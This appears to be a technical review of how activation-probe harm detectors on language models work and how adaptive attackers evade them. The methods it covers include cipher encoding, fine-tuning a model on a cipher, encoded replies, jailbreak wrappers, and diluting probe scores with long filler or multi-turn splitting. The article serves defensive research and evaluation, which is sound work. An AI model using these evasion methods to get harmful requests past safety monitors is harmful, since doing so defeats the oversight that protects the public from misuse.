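# Adaptive attacks on harm detectors that read a language model's activations

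## How a detector reads harm from activations, and what an adaptive attacker changes

An activation detector is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally during a conversation to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. AI companies use such detectors to catch people who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. The companies also train their models to refuse those requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusal (jailbreaks), so the companies add a separate check. Usually that check is another language model that reads the text, but Google now runs activation detectors for cyberattack requests in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them.

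A user can disguise a request, but the model has to work out what the request means in order to answer it, so its activations may reveal that meaning however the request is worded. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed, and judging it requires being precise about what a detector computes, how people score it, and what an attacker can do.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer adds to every token's vector and mixes in information from other tokens. An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives typical lengths of 4,096 numbers in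 Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in two larger Qwen models. A prompt of 200 tokens in an 80-layer model therefore produces 16,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long. None of those numbers is labeled "harmful", and any sign of harm would be a pattern across many of them.

In these models, a token's activation can depend only on the token itself and those before it, so no activation can represent a whole request until the model reaches the request's last token. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, therefore compare reading the activation at the final token of the user's instruction with reading it at the last formatting token before the reply starts, where it may also carry the model's plan for what to say. Other detectors score every token and then combine the scores, for instance by taking their average or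 maximum.

### Training a probe

The standard detector is a linear probe. To build one, a developer collects examples labeled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, saves the activations from a chosen layer, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label from them. Tsatsos does this with only 450 prompts from XSTest, a public test set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions. The two groups share alarming words by design. For example, the set includes a safe question about killing a Python process (a running program) and an unsafe one about killing a person. A probe that only reacts to the word "kill" will therefore do badly on it.

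Write $h$ for the activation. The probe has a weight for each number in $h$, collected in a vector $w$, plus a constant $b$, and its score is

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

The dot product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into an estimated probability of harm, so a score of zero gives one half. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities are high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones.

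In an invented example, activations have two numbers instead of 4,096, and the probe has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. An activation $h = (1.5, 0.5)$ scores $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$, which is a probability of about 82%. Moving the activation to $(2, 1.5)$ gives $4 - 1.5 - 1 = 1.5$ again. Although the activation has changed a good deal, the probe's output is the same because the move was at right angles to $w$. Tsatsos makes the general point that only the component of an activation along $w$ affects the score.

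Because a linear probe reads only one direction, it tolerates a lot of irrelevant variation, but an attacker only has to make an activation look harmless along that direction. Developers can make the attack harder by using non-linear probes or by reading many layers together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. On a stored collection of jailbreaks, this worked better than any smaller selection of layers they tried.

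Developers use probes mainly because they add so little computation that they can run on every token of every conversation. The model already computes its activations to produce a reply, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues put that at about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. They put running even the small 4-billion-parameter Gemma as a separate text classifier at about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that their probes used about a million times less computation than the language-model monitors they compared them with.

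*Activation Monitoring*, a workshop abstract from 2024, reported that probes matched strong text classifiers on accuracy, withstood adversarial attacks better at every level of attacker access, and made errors unrelated to those of the text classifiers. Later results give much less support to the claim about adversarial attacks.

### Thresholds, error rates and rare events

To turn the score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold $\tau$ and flags a case when $s > \tau$. Recall is the share of harmful cases the detector flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so neither means much without the other. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with 1 for perfect ranking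 and 0.5 for chance.

AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they are. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to find "high-stakes" conversations, a broader category than misuse that includes things like medical advice. The workshop version of *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike the training data. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe had a recall of 43%, and the best language-model monitor they tried reached only 55%.

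How much a false-positive rate of 1% matters depends on how rare harm is. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful. A detector with 80% recall flags 80 of the 100. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Of the 1,080 flags in total, 80 are correct, or about 7%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the general formula. With $\pi$ for the share of cases that are harmful, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

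$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 43 of the same service's roughly 10,000 flags would be correct, which is less than half a percent.

Benchmarks hide this because they contain many harmful cases. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that misuse is much rarer in the world than in the datasets built to study it. They therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful cases. Their limit is 10%, which is workable for ranking monitors but would mean about 100,000 false flags in the example above. Companies aim far lower. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in most of their comparisons so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.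 Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Even then many flags will be wrong, which is one reason some systems send flagged cases to a more compute-intensive classifier before refusing anything. Rarity also helps the attacker, because a developer who must keep false alarms rare has to set a high threshold, and a harmful request only needs to score below it to get through.

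A probe's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts it is tested on. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Tsatsos found a wider spread. At their default threshold, his probes flagged 0% to 3% of everyday instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from a different benchmark called OR-Bench. When he set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, depending on the model. Most of the recall was lost because the two benchmarks' prompts were written differently, even though nobody was trying to evade the probes.

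### Wrappers and payload transformations

An attacker wants the model to act on a harmful request, called the payload. The attacker can leave the payload unchanged and put other text around it, called a wrapper, or change the payload itself, which is called a payload transformation.

If the payload is the harmless question "How do I bake bread?", a wrapper might ask the model to play a village baker in a stage comedy and then put the question in exactly those words. A payload transformation might instead spell the question backwards, split it into separate questions about dough and ovens, or ask how flour and yeast become a loaf. Any filter can still find the original words inside the wrapper, but after a transformation they may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

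Wrapping a payload and transforming it affect an activation detector differently. The tokens of a wrapped payload still pass through the model in their original form and order. If the wrapper comes after them, their activations don't change, because a token's activations depend only on that token and those before it. If the wrapper comes before them, their activations may shift. A transformed payload consists of different tokens, so any sign of harm in its activations has to come from the model's own reading of the disguised text. Research on jailbreaks often groups the two together. For example, the list of known jailbreaks that Kramár and colleagues use admits any function that turns one string into another, which covers both. High recall on "jailbreaks" may therefore be weak evidence that a detector catches transformed payloads.

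### What counts as a successful attack

An attack succeeds only if the model gives useful harmful help and the detector raises no flag. Either condition alone is easy to meet and of little use to the attacker. Anyone can avoid a flag by garbling a request so badly that the model can't give a useful answer, and a jailbreak that produces a full answer but raises a flag has not got past the safeguard.

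Measuring only recall can also hide a detector's failures on the harmful requests that the model answers. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers 20, and a detector flags all 80 of the refused requests but only 5 of the answered ones. Its recall is 85%, but 15 of the 20 harmful answers still reach the user. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares monitors set to the same false-positive rate of 1%. For every monitor, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The important measure for safety is the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the detector misses, which can be high even when recall over a whole benchmark looks good.

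Good evaluations check whether the reply is harmful as well as whether the detector flags it. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite attack prompts as stories, they used an automated grader to confirm that the replies were still harmful, because rewriting can make a malicious prompt innocent. Cunningham and colleagues grade each reply against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain, and count it as harmful if it includes at least half as many of them as a reply from the same model without safeguards. For stored jailbreaks, they count the defence as successful if the classifier flags at any point while the model is writing. They acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed, presumably because a flag near the end comes after the user has received most of the answer.

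The word "useful" in the definition matters because disguising a request and its reply makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up the request and obscure the reply on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. This drop is somewhat reassuring for the defender, but the gap between 49% and 32.3% suggests that its size depends a lot on the disguise, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

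An attacker can sometimes evade the detector without making the jailbreak much less effective. The abstract of *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports attacks that reduced the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0% while the jailbreak still succeeded 90% of the time.

### What an attacker may have

Attackers can know different things about a detector, and a result obtained under one assumption about their knowledge may not hold under another. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge, from white-box (everything about the system) through grey-box to black-box (little or nothing), and separately by what the attacker can control.

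An adaptive attacker knows, at a minimum, about the defence. Security researchers normally assume that a system's design is public and that only things like passwords are secret. This assumption is realistic for activation detectors, since Google and Anthropic have both published how they build their probes. They have not published the probes' weights, but an attacker who knows that a probe exists and roughly how developers train one can still target its likely blind spots.

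An attacker who can query a system repeatedly can use the feedback to revise each attempt, and how much they learn depends on the kind of feedback. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish an attacker who receives the model's numerical output scores from one who sees only the finished text. A user of a commercial chatbot normally sees only the text and learns little more than whether the answer arrived. Providers can also limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures the delay that bans cause. Its test attackers keep their accounts during the main evaluation, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

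With the model's weights, an attacker can compute every activation and train a private copy of the probe. They can also calculate exactly how a change in the input would move the score, so they can direct their search instead of relying on trial and error. Someone running a model on their own hardware has no reason to run the detector, but these white-box attacks are still worth studying because an attack developed on an open model sometimes transfers to a closed one, and because they show the worst case.

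Fine-tuning access, which some companies sell as a service, lets an attacker change the model itself by training it further on their own examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists it as a route to dangerous capabilities, between ordinary queries and stolen weights. Fine-tuning threatens a probe because $w$ stays fixed while the activations move. Ordinary training seems to do little damage. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them unchanged to eight later models derived from those bases. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027 either way. Nobody had trained those eight models to fool a probe, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show that a probe would withstand such training.

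### Why a fixed list of attacks flatters a detector

The simplest way to test a detector is to run it on a collection of known attacks. This test is static, because the attacks were written without this defence in mind and nobody revises them when they fail. An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defence, either from a published paper or from watching which attempts get through.

A static test measures a detector's average performance over a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker can keep trying and needs only one attempt to work. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 2.41% of the cases built from their list of existing jailbreaks. If misses were independent, an attacker making 50 different attempts would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one past the probe. The true figure could be well below that because misses aren't independent, but an attacker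 who learns from failures does better than one who picks attempts at random.

The larger problem is that the list covers only what people have already thought of. Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro recast cyberattack prompts as narratives, and the same probe missed 42.46% of those. A probe that differed only in how it combined token scores missed 23%. The paper classes this test as adaptive red teaming, but Gemini wrote each narrative in one attempt and never optimised it against the probe, so it is a second, much harder static test. Someone who saw only the 2.41% would not have expected this result. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

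Attacks tend to succeed far more often than a defence's reported results suggest once researchers adapt them to that defence. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads on a user's behalf). Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a more controlled comparison, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most successful static attack on each text-based defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, because the static attacks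 were run on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 picked as vulnerable. For activation detectors, Derya and Sunar (2026) report in the abstract of *Revisiting JBShield* that a detector with 0% attack success in some earlier settings let through 46.2% of attacks on average when the attacker knew how it worked.

Security researchers have seen this before. NIST notes that defences against adversarial attacks on machine learning have a history of passing weak tests and then failing stronger ones, and it asks for strong adaptive tests to be routine.

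Researchers disagree about how strong the attacker in such a test should be. Nasr and colleagues assume someone with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware could defeat it in a day. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats the attacker's time as the thing to measure, since a safeguard may stop most would-be criminals if getting past it takes weeks of work and gets a string of their accounts banned. Both positions seem reasonable for their purposes, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same detector. An attack success rate therefore means little unless readers know what the attacker was allowed to know and how long they had.

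## Encoded requests: detection depends on whether the model can decode them

An attacker who knows that a provider screens conversations can write a request in a cipher to hide its content from text filters that can't decode it. An activation detector may still catch the request, because the model has to decode it to help, and its activations should then resemble those for the same request in plain text. A probe trained on plain text should therefore also respond to the encoded request.

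If all of this is right, attackers can't use a cipher to get help undetected, because the model can only help with requests it can decode, and the detector can recognize those. Experiments support this for the ciphers that researchers have tried, but the argument has gaps, and some of the most impressive results are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Requests the model cannot read

Small models rarely give harmful help with requests they can't read. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave 300 harmful requests to five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, in plain text and in six altered forms. The models gave harmful help in 22.87% of their replies to the plain-text requests, and Mistral 7B produced about four-fifths of those harmful replies. When the same requests were written in Base64, a standard way of writing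 data as letters and digits, the rate fell to 0.13%, or 2 replies out of 1,500.

Most of that drop came from models misunderstanding the requests, not from good safety behaviour. The model misunderstood the request in 65.6% of the Base64 replies. Mistral 7B, for example, gave a recipe for tomato sauce in reply to a request about attacking a database. Of the 343 requests that had produced harmful help in plain text, 299 led to a misunderstanding in Base64 and only 34 to a refusal or other safe reply. The true rate of misunderstanding may be somewhat lower, since the automated grader chose that label more often than a human did. Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models, gave a safe reply to 83% of the Base64 requests, although a short refusal doesn't show how much of a request a model has understood.

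Models can more easily understand harmful requests, and help with them, when the disguise is lighter. When Maddula replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, the models misunderstood only 6.33% of requests and still gave harmful help with 16.87%. These substitutions can defeat a filter that matches words, but the model usually still understands the request, so its activations should contain something a probe can detect. Maddula did not test any probes.

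### Whether the recovered meaning appears in the activations

Fang and Marks (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason step by step in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. They then looked for English inside the model with the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer. This shows what word the model would produce if it stopped computing there.

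While the model was writing ROT-13, the logit lens often showed the English word it was encoding. The match was best around layer 58 of 80 and poor at layer 40. Fang and Marks could reconstruct much of the reasoning from the activations alone, without being told the cipher.

ROT-13 is an easy case, however, because it maps neatly onto English. Fang and Marks also trained the model on encoded copies of its own earlier English reasoning, and the light form of fine-tuning they used may have left the model's original way of representing English mostly in place. They caution that a code a model developed on its own might not match English as closely.

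### A probe before and after the model learns a cipher

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested whether detection depends on decoding by keeping the probes fixed and changing whether the model could read the cipher. Using Llama-3.1-8B and probes for biological misuse, they encoded users' messages with five character-level ciphers, all rare in training text, and measured the probes' AUROC on the original model. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on each cipher, using encoded versions of ordinary chatbot conversations and examples that explained the encoding, and applied the same probes without retraining them.

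The table gives the AUROC of the paper's own probe, which was trained to use evidence from several stretches of a conversation instead of a few alarming words.

| Type of cipher | Model cannot read it | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Characters written as numbers | 61.26% | 97.97% |
| Letters reordered within each word | 61.95% | 98.78% |
| Letters written as grid coordinates | 61.49% | 97.07% |
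| Neighbouring letters swapped | 64.17% | 98.94% |
| Each letter replaced by another | 61.50% | 98.72% |

Three other kinds of probe gave similar results. Across all four, AUROC ranged from 57.00% to 67.17% before fine-tuning and from 96.48% to 98.94% after it. He et al. give 98.85% as their headline figure and 99.90% for plain text. The small signal before fine-tuning may come from features that a cipher leaves visible, such as message length, or from fragments that the model could still read.

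This is strong evidence that detection depends on decoding. The encoded text was the same before and after fine-tuning, so a probe that reacted only to strange-looking text should have reacted both times. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) also found that a probe trained only on unencoded text detects harmful content written in a cipher once the model has learned to read it.

Ordinary foreign languages provide a related test because the model can already read them without fine-tuning. When He and colleagues trained their probe only on English conversations, it reached an AUROC of 99.88% on English and 99.66% on other languages. Training on many languages raised the second figure only to 99.74%. Translating a harmful request therefore seems to do very little to evade this kind of probe, at least in languages the model knows well.

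The AUROC figures imply that the probe misranks about 1 pair of conversations in 1,000 on plain text, and between 11 and 29 in 1,000 when the conversations are encoded. These figures may hide weaker detection at low false-positive rates, where He and colleagues do not report recall for the ciphers. On two other biology test sets, the same probe averaged an AUROC of 98.21%, but only 82.15% on a version of AUROC limited to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

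Encoding could also shift all the scores up or down without changing AUROC, so a threshold chosen on plain text might miss most encoded requests or flag nearly every encoded message. Tsatsos found that thresholds did not carry over between two sets of plain-text prompts. He advises anyone deploying a probe to recalibrate it on their own data, but a provider can't do that for a private cipher it has never seen.

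### Fine-tuning services and the CIFR benchmark

Few users can teach a commercial model a new cipher just by asking, but an attacker with access to a fine-tuning service can upload training data that teach it one, then use the cipher to request and receive harmful help. A provider that screens the uploaded data may miss the harmful material because it is encoded too. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark called CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness) to compare defences against this attack.

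Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-70B, some for legitimate purposes such as answering questions about proteins and others on harmful material in a cipher. They trained one linear probe on the last token's activations at layer 32 from many of these models, so that it would learn what harmful requests have in common across ciphers. They kept three ciphers out of its training. The first was a letter substitution with a new key, and the training data included two other ciphers of the same kind. The second hid a message in the last words of lines of poetry, while the training data included only a version that used the first words. The third wrote letters as grid coordinates and came from a family that was absent from the training data.

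The paper reports a headline detection accuracy above 99%. The probe identified every harmful request in the four ciphers used in training. On the held-out ciphers, its accuracy was 99.5% for the grid, 99.3% for the poetry and 96.8% for the new letter substitution. The lower accuracy on the letter substitution is a little surprising, because that cipher most resembled the training data. Accuracy was at least 99.6% on harmless requests to the legitimately fine-tuned models.

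The monitors that read text had very uneven results:

- OpenAI's moderation service, a standard filter for harmful text, caught almost nothing in any of the seven ciphers.
- A 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with instructions to watch for encoded messages, caught all the harmful requests in five ciphers. It caught only 80.7% and 45.8% in the two that hid messages in poetry.
- The fine-tuned model, when asked to judge its own inputs, caught 87.4% to 99.9%. A provider can't rely on this, because the attacker trained that model.

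Claude's results suggest that it was detecting whether requests looked encoded rather than what they said. A monitor that rejects anything that looks encoded will do well on gibberish without decoding it, but badly on a message hidden in a poem. Later models may be better at finding such messages, so this comparison could be out of date.

The probe might have used a similar shortcut. All the encoded requests in CIFR are harmful, because Youstra and colleagues did not define legitimate use of the cipher-trained models. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that a message is in cipher, or that the model was trained on one. Such a probe might raise false alarms for a legitimate customer who fine-tuned a model on an unusual notation, and the benchmark would not reveal this. The experiment by He and colleagues is less prone to this problem, because their probe did poorly on the same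 ciphers until the model could read them.

The shortcut might also explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. Youstra and colleagues found that a probe trained only on plain text had limited ability to detect harm in new ciphers, and that adding a single family of ciphers to its training helped a great deal. The scale of their graph suggests that the plain-text probe was still right about 93% of the time or more. The added examples may have taught the probe how harmful requests look across ciphers, or only that encoded text counts as harmful. The training data may also explain part of the difference, because the biology data used by He and colleagues was not purely plain text. It came from a collection of attacks that break up requests and disguise replies.

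In another experiment, Youstra and colleagues fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another probe to what remained. They repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so directions each separated harmful from harmless examples almost perfectly, and some signal remained until about the 300th. This is mildly encouraging, because an attacker who hides a request along one direction may leave traces along others. But the same shortcut could have produced this result, since plain and encoded text probably differ along many directions too.

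CIFR's false-positive rates are also higher than a large chatbot service could accept. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 0.5% of harmless requests on average, five times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for. Raising the threshold to 0.8 brought false positives close to zero, but recall on the worst cipher fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. A fine-tuning service has far fewer customers, so it could perhaps review more flags by hand.

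### What encoding costs the attacker

Encoding also protects the provider independently of detectors, because models reason less well in cipher. In *All Code, No Thought*, Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to reason in 28 ciphers and measured their accuracy on mathematics problems. Accuracy could fall sharply even in ciphers that the models translated accurately into English. Frontier models reasoned well in ROT-13 but struggled with less common ciphers. Skill in a cipher correlated with how often the cipher appeared in the models' training text, and extra fine-tuning data improved that skill only slowly.

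Youstra and colleagues also found a large loss of accuracy, which shrank as models improved. They fine-tuned four models on a letter-substitution cipher and tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.4% in plain text and 24% in cipher, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 fell from 96.3% to 70%. Youstra and colleagues also tried two stronger forms of encryption but dropped them because the model could not write harmful replies in them even after fine-tuning.

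An attacker would benefit if a model decoded a request well enough to give a useful answer while its activations revealed too little for the probe to detect. He and colleagues measured only models that had not learned a cipher and models that had, so they have no data on the stages in between. But their probe reached 98.72% on a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using the same type of cipher that reduced another group's Llama-3.1-8B to guessing on ARC-Challenge. The two groups trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model may reveal the subject of a request well before it can reason about it in cipher, which would favour the defender.

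Encoding only a request and its answer probably reduces a model's accuracy less than Guo and colleagues measured, because they tested models that reason in cipher. An attacker can instead let the model reason in plain language and encode just the request and answer. That reasoning can expose the request to a monitor, so how much accuracy the attacker has to give up depends on whether the provider monitors reasoning.

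Recent measurements suggest that providers should not rely at all on encoding to reduce a model's performance. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers, on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. These averages include jailbreaks without ciphers, which generally reduce performance less. Much of the improvement came from better decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Performance still fell more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning than on simple recall, and a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% in a preliminary test on a task with many steps. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to lose less.

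As models get better at reading ciphers, they give more useful answers to encoded requests, but the meaning of those requests should also become easier to detect with a probe on the model's activations. A small text classifier does not benefit from this improvement and may fall further behind the model it guards in reading ciphers.

### Replies that only the user decodes

A user can also ask in plain words, have the model encode its answer, and decode it on their own computer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove that a filter that sees only the replies would have to block all of them to keep the user from recovering forbidden content. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter doesn't know which one is in use. Any reply the filter allows could then be an encoded version of one it blocks.

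The proof doesn't apply to a detector that reads the request or the model's activations, because these contain information that the final reply lacks. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested a simple case in a different field, privacy. Their probe looked for attempts to extract a patient's private details from an AI assistant, and they told the assistant to shift every letter of its replies by three places. The probe remained accurate at all but the earliest layers, though the gap between its scores for harmful and harmless prompts narrowed slightly. This was an easy test because the request was in plain text and the probe read it before the assistant replied. The ROT-13 experiment by Fang and Marks is more informative about probes that read a reply as the model writes it, because the English words were still in the activations while the output was in cipher.

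The decoding argument fails if the model can respond without decoding a harmful meaning. For example, a user who asks only for harmless-looking parts and combines them later gives the model nothing harmful to decode. The argument is also weaker for codes that hide information in ordinary-looking word choices. Youstra and colleagues mention recent work on such codes but did not train their probes to detect them.

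### Fixed ciphers are a weak test

These experiments used ciphers chosen in advance, and none tested a probe against an attacker who was trying to fool it. He et al. describe their threat model as largely static, and Youstra et al. list the lack of adaptive attacks as a limitation.

An adaptive attacker might try many encodings that the model can read and keep those that score lowest on the probe, or optimise the rest of the input against the probe. A customer of a fine-tuning service might also be able to train the model to represent harmful requests differently while teaching it a cipher. He et al. did not test this, since they fine-tuned their models only to read and write a cipher.

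## Requests split across a long text, several turns or several accounts

An attacker can hide a plain-language request by placing it in the middle of a very long document, building it up over a dozen messages, or sending it in pieces from several accounts. A detector may score every token sensibly and still miss the attack because of how it combines the scores. For long documents this is mostly an engineering problem, and Google has solved much of it. Conversations that escalate slowly are harder to detect. If the pieces of a request are individually harmless and arrive separately, a detector that judges them one at a time cannot catch the attack.

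### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe that scores every token produces a list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and has to turn them into one score for the whole text, a step called pooling. McKenzie and colleagues considered six ways of doing this. The simplest is the mean:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$$

Every harmless token lowers the mean score. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 50 tokens, each scoring +8, and the other 9,950 tokens each score −2. The mean is $(50 \times 8 - 9{,}950 \times 2)/10{,}000 = -1.95$. Without the request, the mean would be −2, so the detector can barely distinguish the two texts.

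Attention weighting lets the probe learn which tokens matter. Training fits a second vector $q$, which sets how much weight each token's activation $h_t$ gets:

$$S_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_{t} e^{q \cdot h_t}\, s_t}{\sum_{t} e^{q \cdot h_t}}$$

If the probe gives each harmful token in the example 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the score rises to about +2.3, and a detector with a threshold of zero catches the request. But harmless tokens still have some weight, so enough of them will bring the score back below zero. In a text of a million tokens, the same request with the same weights scores about −1.9.

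The maximum, $S_{\max} = \max_t s_t$, avoids this problem. It stays at +8 however much harmless text surrounds the request, but one harmless token with a freakishly high score is enough to raise a flag. A compromise is the maximum of rolling means, which averages the scores in every window of $m$ consecutive tokens and takes the highest average:

$$S_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t \geq m}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j$$

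With $m = 10$, some windows lie entirely inside the 50-token request, so the result is still +8. A single odd token is now averaged with nine neighbours, which lowers the result. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their token scores for the same reason. They average over 16 tokens during training but use a running average in deployment, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

But smoothing works well only if the evidence of harm is concentrated somewhere in the text. If the 50 harmful tokens were scattered singly, the highest-scoring window would hold one of them and nine harmless tokens, and would average −1. The example is a little artificial, because a single word rarely looks harmful. A token's activation also reflects the tokens before it, so the later parts of a scattered request may score higher than the earlier ones.

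### What the maximum costs in false alarms

Taking a maximum gives a long harmless text many chances to set off the detector. The text of 10,000 tokens contains 9,991 windows of ten tokens. If the windows were independent and each had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident, the chance that at least one did would be about 1%, ten times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed in most of their comparisons. For a text of 900,000 tokens, it would be about 59%. Neighbouring windows overlap, so false alarms cluster and the real figures would be lower, but the developer would still need a higher threshold for long texts, which would let weaker signs of harm through.

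The developer could instead keep the mean and lower the threshold. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a test in which harmless sentences added after a harmful prompt lowered its mean score from 7.86 to −3.8. Harmless prompts averaged −23.69, so the two groups were still far apart. A new threshold of −18, set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, caught every harmful prompt in the test, even with 256 added sentences.

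This worked because the mean can't fall below the average score of the filler, which here was above the threshold. The paper acknowledges that filler chosen to score very low could pull the mean under the threshold. A detector with this threshold might also flag the same filler when it contains no harmful request.

The paper's other solution weights each token by its own score:

$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{\beta s_t}\, s_t}{\sum_t e^{\beta s_t}}$$

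Low-scoring filler then has almost no effect on the pooled score, which stayed at 57, against a threshold of 6, through all 256 added sentences. McKenzie and colleagues had used the same idea in their softmax probe. When the constant $\beta$ is large, the formula behaves much like a maximum, so stray high scores in long harmless texts probably cause a similar problem.

Dilution also affects models that judge text by reading it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. Llama 3 then found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences it flagged were harmless.

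### Long prompts on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran the most realistic test of pooling by inserting harmful cybersecurity requests into large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts they used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. They trained most of their probes only on shorter prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive.

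The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and the share of harmless cases it flagged. The harmless conversations in the last column are a hard test because they discuss security and resemble attacks.

| Detector | Long prompts: missed | Long prompts: false positives | Multi-turn: missed | Multi-turn: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
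| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
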